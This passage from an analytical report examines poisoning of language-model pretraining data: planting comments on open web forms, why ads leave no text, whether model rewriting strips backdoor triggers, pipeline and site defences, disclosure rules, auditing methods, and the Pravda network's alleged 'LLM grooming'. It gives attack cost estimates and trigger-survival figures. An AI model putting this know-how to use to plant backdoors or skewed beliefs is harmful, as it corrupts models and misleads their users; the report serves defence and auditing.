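| Lowest dose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model | 10,400 | 260,000 | 8 to 34 million |
| The same 0.001% in Dolma 3 Mix | 1.2 million | 30 million | 0.9 to 3.9 billion |

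The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 100, and which one applies depends on whether the effect is determined by the absolute amount of poison or by its share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues' results suggest the absolute amount, but their largest corpus was less than 1% of the size of Dolma 3 Mix. If the share matters, the attack is close to impossible, because the attacker would need to post 30 million comments, and a crawl the size of October 2026's would contain about 17 million pages with open comment forms, by the lower estimate.

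If the absolute amount of planted text matters, the attacker would need to publish about a quarter of a million comments, which is a lot for one person but not for an organisation that already runs automated accounts. Those comments would shift how a small chatbot compares two rival companies by a few points. Longer comments would reduce the number needed, but moderators would notice them more easily.

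### Why advertisements leave no text behind

Graf and colleagues found that almost nothing from programmatic advertisements, which advertising networks place automatically without asking the site's owner to approve each one, would get into a text corpus. Advertising still looks like an easier way to put words on other people's pages, since a buyer can pay for space on thousands of sites at once.

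When a reader opens a page, a script runs an auction for the advertising space and then loads the winning advertisement. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it stores the page without that advertisement. In a study of more than a million advertising spaces on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, 6.9% were fragments the researchers couldn't classify, and 0.15% were image banners. They found no text advertisements.

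A commercial developer's crawler might run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. Most of the spaces now filled, but 75.9% of them held an iframe, a separate page embedded in the first. Browsers isolate an iframe that comes from another site, so a program that reads the surrounding page can't read the advertisement inside. Another 5.6% of the spaces held readable text, but the researchers found that none of it came from an advertiser. About two thirds was topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no advertisement to place, and the rest was stray program code.

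In HALFLIFE's terms, the chance of capture is practically zero, and so is the inclusion probability, however many sites accept the advertisements. Advertising networks use iframes to separate advertisements from host pages. This protection is a side effect of that design and could weaken if the design changed.

The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, affiliate links or banners that a site sells directly. Graf and colleagues left these out because the site's owner chooses or approves them, which makes them hard to place on a very large scale. A sponsored article is ordinary page text, so a crawler would store it like any other article.

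### What happens when a model rewrites the page

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, had a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrase pages from C4 in several styles, such as Wikipedia's or a question-and-answer format. Training on a mixture of original and rewritten text was about three times faster than training on the original text alone. They gave the paraphrasing model at most 300 tokens at a time, because it tended to lose information when it rewrote longer passages.

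Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives rewriting by a language model. They took pages with planted comments that had passed every filter, split them into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They then checked the rewritten text for four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues had used in their pretraining experiments.

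| Planted text | Pages | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the user's words | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger in a harmful question and answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than its rival | 300 | 65.3% |

A model asked for good prose removes a string of random characters as a mistake, which helps against backdoors because they need the exact trigger. In the third row, the harmful answers survived on 70.0% of the pages, but without the trigger, a model trained on those pages no longer learns the backdoor. A claim about a company is ordinary prose, so the rewriting model usually keeps it, as it is supposed to.

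Rewriting may still weaken the claims that survive. Only 34.3% of the pages kept both the claim and its question-and-answer form, and claims without that form left no lasting preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model. But a developer who rewrote pages as questions and answers, one of the styles Maini and colleagues tested, could give a planted claim that form even if the attacker hadn't.

The protection against backdoors also depends on whether the developer keeps the original pages. Maini and colleagues mixed them in equal amounts with the rewritten ones so that the model would also learn to handle messy text with typing errors. With this recipe, a trigger removed by rewriting is still in the original, and a planted claim will often be in the corpus twice. Rewriting removes a backdoor only if the developer discards the original text, and then the model gets less practice with the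 typing errors its users make.

Newer work applies rewriting to pages that developers would otherwise throw away. *RePro* (2025) reports that using computing power to rewrite low-quality web text produced a better 1-billion-parameter model than using it for more training on unaltered pages. The method rewrites text up to 2.9 times faster than Maini and colleagues' method and up to 87 times faster than ReWire, so more developers can use it. But it could also bring back planted text, since a claim on a page that scored too low for the corpus could return in polished sentences. Developers could reduce this risk by applying the blocklist and any source checks before rewriting.

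### Defences in the pipeline and on the site

Graf and colleagues propose that developers remove comments or filter them separately when extracting a page's text. Resiliparse already has a setting that determines whether comment sections count as main content, and trafilatura can include or exclude the comments at the bottom of an article. When the program recognises a comment section correctly, excluding it brings the chance of capture close to zero, whatever the attacker writes.

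Removing comments has a disadvantage, since they are sometimes the best part of a page. On a plumbing forum, for instance, the answer to a question is in a reply. A developer could remove the comments under news articles and blog posts but keep forum threads, since classifiers that sort pages by format already exist. This would leave forums exposed to planted text, though posting on them usually requires an account.

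Developers could also give less weight to pages whose forms accept text without an account. Going by the figures behind the 0.03% estimate, these are about 0.8% of pages, so a developer could drop all of them and lose little data. Even if the share were 4%, the loss would be small next to what the other filters remove. However, this would penalise blogs whose owners moderate comments carefully, and a crawler can't easily tell those from unattended ones.

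Their third proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page and flag those that have gained new comments. Used alone, this would flag every lively discussion. It would work better combined with a search for similar comments that appear on unrelated sites within a few weeks, which deduplication of whole pages misses. An attacker planting a quarter of a million comments would have to either repeat text heavily or produce a great many different texts. A program can easily find the repetition if it examines comments separately from articles.

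Website owners can lower the first of the three chances by requiring accounts, limiting how often a visitor can post, or using moderation tools that look for repetitive comments. They already have a reason to do this because their readers dislike spam. About 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' table use WordPress, so a stricter WordPress default would close more comment sections to anonymous posting than owners acting individually could. The new default would not affect comments already stored in old snapshots, which a developer can remove only when extracting the text.

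## What closed developers' secrecy hides from attackers and from auditors

Graf and colleagues could estimate the chance of planting a comment at about 0.13% because Ai2 publishes the filters behind Dolma 3. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can repeat that calculation for the models most people use. These companies keep their data recipes secret mainly for commercial reasons, but the secrecy also prevents attackers from calculating their chances and outside researchers from searching the data for planted text.

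### What the companies publish about their data

Documents released with a new model usually cover its training data in a paragraph or two. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and other material such as synthetic data. It mentions deduplication and classification but doesn't say what the classifiers select. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists deduplication, safety filtering, quality filtering and compliance with robots.txt in equally general terms.

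*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Twenty of these concern training data, such as the top five sources of each kind of data, its size and languages, and whether outsiders can access it. The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, slightly above the 37 of 2023.

The fall in scores overstates the change in transparency, because the researchers replaced many indicators and made several stricter. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's results summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies again tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquire data and what it contains.

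Publishing a model's weights doesn't make its data public. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights, yet they averaged 30. IBM scored 95, so a large company can disclose far more than its rivals do. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may gain more from openness.

### The European Union's training-data summaries

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the provider of any new general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the rule from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

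For most of the first year, the best-known developers published little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* compared what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about their new models with the template and found nothing close to the required detail. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, in Tech Policy Press, still reported no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

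Developers published several summaries just before enforcement began. Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July 2026, about eight months after the company released the first of those models. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July, respectively. The table compares three summaries and includes grades from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin.

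| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| Public web dataset named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Company's own crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Link to a list of crawlers |
| Crawling period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only a knowledge cut-off, January 2025 |
| Crawled websites named | None | None | None |
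| AIAL grade for transparency | C+ | C | C+ |
| AIAL grade for usefulness | D+ | D+ | C |

The template calls for the most relevant websites, but all three companies describe kinds of site instead. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes academic repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) mentions reference and mathematics sites, along with addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists educational, government, legal and research websites.

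OpenAI was founded in 2015, but it does not explain how its crawling period could begin in 2013.

These answers fall short of the template, which asks for the names of the top 10% of domains by amount of content, in a separate file if necessary. But the Commission's notice also describes this as a summary "in a summarised narrative form", and companies may have taken that as permission to describe the sites without naming them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawls.

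AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tracker, has since grown to cover 80 summaries. By its preliminary count, another 46 models lack one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which both favour open training data, have the highest grades.

### What a complete summary would still leave out

Full compliance would help less with poisoning than the law's wording suggests, because the list of domains covers only pages that the company or someone working for it crawled. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so the company would not have to list a propaganda site that reached the model through it.

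Large sites would also be more likely to appear on the list. Common Crawl held roughly 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site by late 2025, while the average domain in a monthly crawl has about 65. If a company's own crawler had collected the Pravda site on a similar scale, the site would probably be in the top 10%. A small planted site would not be, and if someone planted a comment on a newspaper's website, the list would show only the newspaper's name.

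Companies have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data they used for that type of content. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of Dolma 3 Mix, so a developer with the same recipe wouldn't have to name them. The Commission doesn't require the exact mixture of sources because it considers that commercially sensitive. For the total amount of text, a company only has to choose one of three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

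### How secrecy gets in an attacker's way

Someone who runs a website can see GPTBot's visits in the server log, but can't tell whether OpenAI used a page once, several times or not at all. Someone who posts comments on other people's sites can't even see the log.

The dates that developers publish do little to help an attacker who wants to reach a particular model. OpenAI collected some of Astra's data as late as 6 August 2026, less than a month before release, and Anthropic collected some of Opus 5's data in July, the month it released the model. But these dates also cover post-training data, and the collection of web text for pretraining may have ended much earlier. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 with a knowledge cut-off of January 2025, so text published that spring was probably too late to be included.

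The attacker also gets no feedback until the company releases the model. The attacker can then easily test a backdoor by typing in the trigger. But if nothing happens, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the pages, a filter removed them, too few survived, or post-training erased the effect. With Olmo 3, the attacker could search the public corpus to find out.

Belief manipulation is harder to check. Graf and colleagues measured a shift of a few percentage points by training a clean model of the same size and comparing the two. Nobody outside OpenAI has a clean copy of Astra for such a comparison. If its answers favor Boeing over Airbus, the cause could be the planted comments, genuine articles or post-training.

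### Why this may be weak protection

An attacker can try to poison a model's pretraining data without knowing how the developer collects and filters it. Graf and colleagues assumed an attacker who can't see the developer's code, data or weights but can run the public filtering tools, and still judged that planting text through comments was feasible. Their estimate depends on Dolma 3's filters being a fair substitute for private ones.

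There is some evidence that closed developers' data pipelines resemble open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Common Crawl, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe deduplication and some kind of filtering. Meta keeps its data private, but the outline of the Llama 3 pipeline it published in 2024 includes MinHash deduplication and fastText quality classifiers, which the open corpora also use. Methods probably also spread between companies because engineers change employers and read the same papers.

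Keeping the filters secret may do little to hinder attackers who plant comments, since rewording comments to suit the filters brought no significant gain in Graf and colleagues' test. Secrecy probably matters more against people who control the whole page.

Uncertainty about the success rate also means more work for the attacker, but it doesn't make the attack impossible. At Graf and colleagues' rate, planting 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts. If a private pipeline were ten times stricter, it would take 1.9 million. An attacker unsure which rate applied could plan for the stricter one, since a few thousand extra documents would do the attacker no harm unless they led to discovery. That many attempts would be expensive for a lone activist, but might not be for a government agency.

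Security engineers also distrust secrecy on principle. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, because such knowledge eventually leaks. Only the key, which is easy to change, should have to stay secret. By this standard, a developer should ask whether its pipeline would stop attackers who know how it works.

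### Why private pipelines may differ

The public pipelines are imperfect stand-ins for private ones because their results differ widely. In the test by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, C4's rules kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text and DCLM-Baseline's kept 0.1%. An attacker who had tested only C4 would have expected about 500 times as much text to get through as DCLM-Baseline allows. A private pipeline's rate could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

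The EU summaries also describe steps that the open corpora lack. OpenAI says it looks for opt-out signals aimed at GPTBot when it uses public web datasets. A site that blocks GPTBot but allows Common Crawl's crawler might be missing from Astra, even though FineWeb could include it. OpenAI also uses data from partnerships, private datasets, and synthetic text from its earlier models, and Anthropic uses text from physical books. These sources don't remove planted web pages, but they may reduce the web's share of the training data.

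Direct evidence about private filters is scarce. Common Crawl stored nearly 10,000 pages from one Russian influence operation in 2023, yet DFRLab couldn't get a Llama model to reproduce any of them. This test can't show whether Meta's filters removed the pages or the model trained on them without memorising them.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fit perfectly either. A developer can change the thresholds and classifiers before each training run, much as a soldier changes a cipher key, so keeping those details private is reasonable. But secrecy doesn't help a filter that can't distinguish a true article from a well-written false one.

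Secrecy probably protects best against attackers who need precision, such as those trying to reach a particular model before its cut-off. It does much less against attackers who publish for years and don't care which model picks up their text. Companies could keep their thresholds private while naming their largest sources. Attackers can already guess that big news and reference sites are in the data, so they would learn little from the names.

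### What auditors lose

A researcher who knows about a propaganda campaign can search Olmo 3's corpus for the campaign's articles, count them, and check which snapshot each one came from. The same researcher can do almost none of this for a closed model. Common Crawl's public index is little help because, as AIAL notes, most providers don't say which version they used, so outsiders can't work out which web pages those providers started with.

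Company staff can search their pretraining data for planted content, and some presumably do, but they may not recognise an influence campaign's newest websites. Groups such as DFRLab track these campaigns and their sites but can't see the data. If a company reports finding nothing, outsiders can't verify it.

Lawsuits sometimes reveal more than disclosure rules do. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, and AIAL found nothing about this in Anthropic's summary. This matters for poisoning because strangers can plant text in comments.

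The Commission also recommends that companies voluntarily tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a given website and used its content for training. This would be useful to a newspaper, but the owner of a propaganda site also holds the rights to its articles, so a company that answered everyone would give attackers the feedback they now lack. The company could instead answer only a few vetted researchers, who could send it lists of suspect domains and receive counts in return. Outsiders could then check for known campaigns without the company publishing its corpus.

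### Text completion

Without access to the corpus, outsiders can only test the finished model. The simplest test is to give it the opening of a known article and see whether it continues the text word for word. A model is very unlikely to produce several exact sentences of an obscure article by chance, so a long match is strong evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data.

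The test works best on base models, because post-training often teaches chat models to avoid reciting long passages. DFRLab therefore used Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of the few very large base models that anyone can use. Its pretraining data ends in December 2023, so testing it can't show whether newer models learned from newer campaigns. Commercial chatbots sometimes reproduce memorised text, but a chatbot's failure to reproduce a passage is little evidence that the passage was missing from its training data.

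Even with a base model, failing to extract a page's text is weak evidence that the page wasn't in the training data. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times, and deduplication is meant to remove the repeats. A false claim in 300 differently worded articles could change a model's beliefs even if the model can't recite any of them. If the model does recite an article, that doesn't show which page it came from, because dozens of sites may have carried it.

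An accidental error gave a clearer result on closed models. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that had spread through scientific papers. It arose partly because the software that digitised papers from the 1950s joined words from two columns. The researchers gave models passages that led up to the phrase. OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later commercial models completed them with the error, while older models did not. The researchers thought Common Crawl was the most likely source. The case shows how a rare enough error can reveal what a closed model has learned.

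### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to decide whether a model trained on a particular text, even when it can't recite it. Training on a text usually makes it slightly more predictable to the model. The usual measure is the model's average surprise, or loss:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is a text of n tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A low loss may mean that the model was trained on the text, or that the text is easy to predict, such as a standard legal notice. Researchers try to correct for this by subtracting the loss of another model that was not trained on the text, but it is hard to be sure what a comparison model was trained on.

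The signal is faint when a page appears once among trillions of tokens. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 pages, of which 100 were in the corpus, with a test that catches 30% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

Correct flags: 100 × 0.30 = 30

False flags: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

30 ÷ (30 + 495) ≈ 5.7%

About one flagged page in eighteen would have been in the training data. Combining the scores of hundreds of pages from one site would help, but only if the auditor could compare them with similar pages known not to be in the training data.

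Auditors can't run the test in this form on most closed models, because it requires the model's probability for every token in a text they supply, and chat interfaces don't provide that. Companies could run it internally, although they would do better to search their training data.

### Canary strings

A canary is a unique string that somebody puts into a document so that they can later check whether a model trained on it. A publisher could generate 1,000 random strings of the same form, publish one, and keep the other 999 private. If a model has never seen the published string, it has no reason to prefer it, and the chance that it gives that string the highest probability of the 1,000 is:

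P(published string ranks first by chance) = 1 / 1,000 = 0.1%

The private strings solve the comparison problem by showing how the model treats text that it definitely didn't train on. But the ranking still requires the model's probabilities. With a closed chatbot, the publisher can only try to make it recite the string, which usually works only if the string was repeated many times in the training data.

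The test files in BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, all contain the same canary string so that developers can find and exclude them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake, and in 2024 users got Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recite the string. The model could have learned the string from web pages that quoted it, so reciting it doesn't prove that the model trained on the tests themselves.

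Bouaziz and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the same idea, with hidden prompts and responses. Their method poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens, but in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens that share would be up to 500 million tokens, far more than most publishers own. The method might need much less text if its success depends on the amount of poisoned text rather than its share of the corpus, as with the gibberish backdoor, but they did not test it at that scale.

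Canaries also have to be in the text before it is collected for training. A newspaper can put them in its own articles, but an auditor can't add them to propaganda that somebody else has already published.

### Invented facts that chatbots have repeated

Several people have put invented facts online to see whether chatbots would repeat them. In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain described publishing an article on his own website that ranked him among the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism. ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim within a day. Neither company could have trained and released a new model that quickly, so the systems must have retrieved the article from the web.

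A longer-lasting medical hoax began in 2024, when Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and put blog posts and fake research papers about it online. Within weeks, chatbots were describing it as real, which again suggests retrieval rather than training. If a model released in 2026 describes the condition, the cause is less clear, because the papers have been online long enough to reach its training data.

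Both experiments showed that chatbots rely on thin evidence about subjects nobody else has written about, but neither showed that a model had learned the invented fact in pretraining. To test that, an experimenter would have to publish a harmless invented claim, keep it online past a model's training cut-off, and then question the model with search turned off. They would also need to ask about several similar claims they never published, since a chatbot may agree with almost any plausible suggestion. If the model endorsed the unpublished claims just as often, its agreement with the published one would not show that it had learned the claim in pretraining.

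## The Pravda network and other alleged state attempts to reach training data

The hot-dog ranking and the invented eye condition were small experiments by individuals. Researchers have accused state propagandists of trying something similar on a huge scale, and the best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It is fairly clear what the network publishes and how few people read it, but the evidence that its operators are writing for language models is mostly circumstantial. No study has shown that the network changed what a model learned in pretraining.

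### Who built the sites and what they publish

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 websites that share servers, page designs and methods. The oldest, some of them from 2013, carry local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine. Five more, whose names include "pravda" (Russian for "truth"), began publishing in June 2023 for readers in Western countries that support Ukraine. They have no link to the Russian news outlets called Pravda, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025).

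The sites produce no original articles. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translates them, often poorly. One French article turned the surname of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, into "The Column". Between late June and mid-September 2023, the five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles, or about 340 per site per day.

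In a second report the same month, VIGINUM identified the company that built and ran the sites as TigerWeb, a web developer in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had worked for an enterprise under the Crimean government's information ministry. VIGINUM suspects that TigerWeb works for a client, but could not identify one. It also found technical similarities with Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but could not confirm a direct link. The Russian state's role is therefore a reasonable inference, but it is not documented.

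The network kept growing after it was exposed. A few weeks after VIGINUM's first report, EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported that the network had expanded considerably. By early 2025 it had sites for much of Africa and Asia, for individual languages such as Basque, and for subjects such as NATO and Emmanuel Macron.

### The case that language models are the intended readers

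In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, proposed that the network's main audience is automated systems. Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass publication meant to shape what language models learn or cite.

Its main argument is that the sites serve human readers too badly to be meant for them. They have no search function, scrolling often fails, and pictures overlap the text. Few people visit them. The US site received 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Of the 67 Telegram channels the sites link to, half had eight subscribers or fewer. Russian propagandists have spent heavily to reach human audiences elsewhere, so the researchers thought neglect on this scale was probably deliberate.

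They also pointed to the timing, dating the network's creation to February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sites use search-engine optimisation, which makes pages easier for automated systems to find. The wider network had also republished material from CopyCop, a Russian operation that uses language models to write its articles.

The timing argument is weak because the Pravda sites applied an old method to new countries. TigerWeb's founder had been registering nearly identical news portals for a decade, including 25 on a single day in December 2013, and the 41 sites for Ukraine date from April to December 2022. The operators can also attract people when they try. The social media account of Crimea News, one of their older sites, had more than 16,000 followers.

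The poor design could also mean that a client pays TigerWeb for volume, which would leave it little reason to fix the scrolling. This is a guess, because there is no public evidence of how anyone pays TigerWeb, but it fits the known facts about as well as LLM grooming does. Search optimisation doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because a site that wants human visitors from Google needs it too.

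The American Sunlight Project said the operators may have motives other than reaching training data, such as saturating the web so that people and Wikipedia articles cite their pages, or making a claim more believable by repeating it in many places. It added that all these aims could coexist. The project used cautious words such as "appears" and "may", but later accounts were often less careful.

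The clearest statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow who runs fake local news sites. He told a round table there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, quotes the speech in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) and argues that the Pravda network appears to be carrying out his idea. But NewsGuard does not report that Dougan runs the network or speaks for its operators. His speech shows that the idea was circulating among propagandists in Moscow, but he gave it about two years after the first Pravda domain appeared.

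### How an estimate of 3.6 million articles changed in the retelling

Nearly every account of the network says that it publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project based this on ten of the network's 97 sites, counting what each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025. The ten sites published 2,134 articles between them:

2,134 ÷ 10 = 213.4 articles per site in 48 hours

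213.4 × 97 ≈ 20,700 articles across the network in 48 hours

20,700 × 182.5 ≈ 3.8 million articles a year

The report gives 20,273 articles per 48 hours, which matches 95 sites at the sample's average rate, and rounds the annual rate down to "more than 3.6 million". These details matter less than the small sample. The Serbian-language site alone published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles from the ten sampled sites. The site for the United States, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than those ten sites combined, so the researchers thought their figure was probably too low. Articles are also often copies or translations of the same item, so there are far fewer distinct texts than pages.

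NewsGuard used this rate, measured in early 2025, to estimate that 3.6 million articles were published in 2024, and said that they "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) then credited the American Sunlight Project with finding that the articles had reached chatbots, although the project had not measured this. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) said that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard referred to "retrieved data" in its opening sentence but also discussed training data later in its report, so Meduza was only partly responsible for the confusion.

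### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard audited ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using 15 false claims that the network had spread. One was that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. For each claim, analysts gave every chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt that tried to make it produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it, and the rest took no position.

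Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a smaller test on 22 April 2025, published as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They gave four chatbots 13 prompts in both Manchester and Bern, and repeated every combination four times. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five copied very specific claims from Pravda articles.

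| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims, three ways) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |
| Named results for each chatbot | No | Yes |

The audits differ much more on how often chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they linked to the network, and their designs explain part of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to extract misinformation, and the company did not publish separate rates for its three kinds of prompt, so its overall figure doesn't measure how often honest questions get false answers. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for counting claims that chatbots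 had flagged as disinformation and for not publishing all its prompts.

NewsGuard's audit also had no baseline, since all 15 claims came from the Pravda network, so it can't show whether chatbots handle other false claims better. In mid-2024, the company had tested ten chatbots on stories from Dougan's fake news sites and found a nearly identical rate, 32%. If chatbots repeat about a third of whatever false stories NewsGuard gives them under these prompts, the figure is little evidence of an effect specific to the Pravda network.

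Alyukov and colleagues' 5% figure comes from 416 answers to only 13 prompts, each asked 32 times, so a different choice of claims could have changed it considerably. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, far above the average. The researchers describe the study as preliminary and warn against generalising from it.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to Pravda sites to data voids, subjects with so little reliable material online that unreliable pages dominate. Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the researchers' own very specific prompts, mainly about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None were responses to the three broad claims. When a subject had proper news coverage, the chatbots found it.

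VIGINUM had seen the same pattern in ordinary search results in 2023. The French Pravda site was not among the first Google results for a general search such as "France Ukraine", but it ranked first for a narrow search related to that week's news.

Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, only four used a Pravda page to support a false claim. About two thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. A third presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports", which could easily leave a reader thinking that the matter was open.

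Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids and grooming as competing explanations, and reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links in response to all kinds of prompts. This reasoning is the least convincing part of the paper. A network that copies everything pro-Kremlin channels publish will fill many data voids whether or not its operators planned it, and a groomer would succeed in those voids first because there is no competing content. Data voids explain when a chatbot cites Pravda but can't settle why the sites exist. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but argue that such a campaign would concentrate on obscure stories, which this network doesn't do.

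### Why both audits mostly tested live search

The dates show that live search supplied at least some of the answers. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 for a false story that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, and NewsGuard published its report only two weeks later. Alyukov and colleagues also used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots, which they chose partly because the chatbots were connected to major search engines.

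In NewsGuard's test, the false answers without Pravda links are harder to interpret. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim and 56 linked to the network, so at least 95 false answers had no such link. The chatbots could have learned those claims in training, found them through search without citing the page, or accepted the premise of a leading question. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, but they can account for only some of the 95.

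Even a claim that a model had learned in training would be hard to attribute to this network, because its sites copy everything from elsewhere and the model could have learned the claim from the original Telegram channel or news agency site. To isolate the network's effect, an auditor would have to turn search off and compare stories the network had spread widely with ones it had not copied from the same sources, which neither audit did.

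### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

In April 2026, DFRLab examined the Common Crawl archive. Its findings are more useful than either audit for judging pretraining, but its conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is stronger than they support. The network's English-language site grew from 37 articles in Common Crawl to about 40,000 in a year. DFRLab attributes this growth partly to a robots.txt file and a sitemap that make the site easy to crawl, and partly to a higher priority in Common Crawl's ranking. Neither file is evidence of grooming, since any publisher who wants search traffic has them.

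Archived pages must still pass filtering to reach training data. About 5% of ordinary pages pass Dolma 3's main filters before deduplication. At that rate, about 2,000 of the 40,000 pages would remain. The share should be higher for English pages but would be lower for copies of the same story.

Two thousand documents is eight times the 250 used to plant the gibberish backdoor, but like Poison Fountain's output, they would not all reinforce the same thing. If 1% of the surviving documents repeated a particular false claim, that would be 20 documents. They might matter in a data void but would have little effect on a subject that thousands of newspapers have covered.

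The English-language site almost certainly did not affect Olmo 3, because the model's last Common Crawl snapshot dates from December 2024, when the archive held very little of the site. Models with later data are more exposed. FineWeb's public releases extend into 2025, so a researcher could count how many of the archived articles passed a real filtering pipeline.

### Testing a model on other state propaganda

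DFRLab could not run its text-completion test on most of the Pravda articles because the network published them after the December 2023 cut-off of Llama 3.1 405B Base. It instead gave the model the openings of older texts from other operations.

| Material | In Common Crawl | What Llama did with the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | 37 articles by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
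| RT article on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Completed it almost word for word |
| RRN, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Did not reproduce the text |
| News pages of the Chinese Glassbridge network | Empty shells | Did not reproduce the text |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Stored with its text | Completed it almost word for word |

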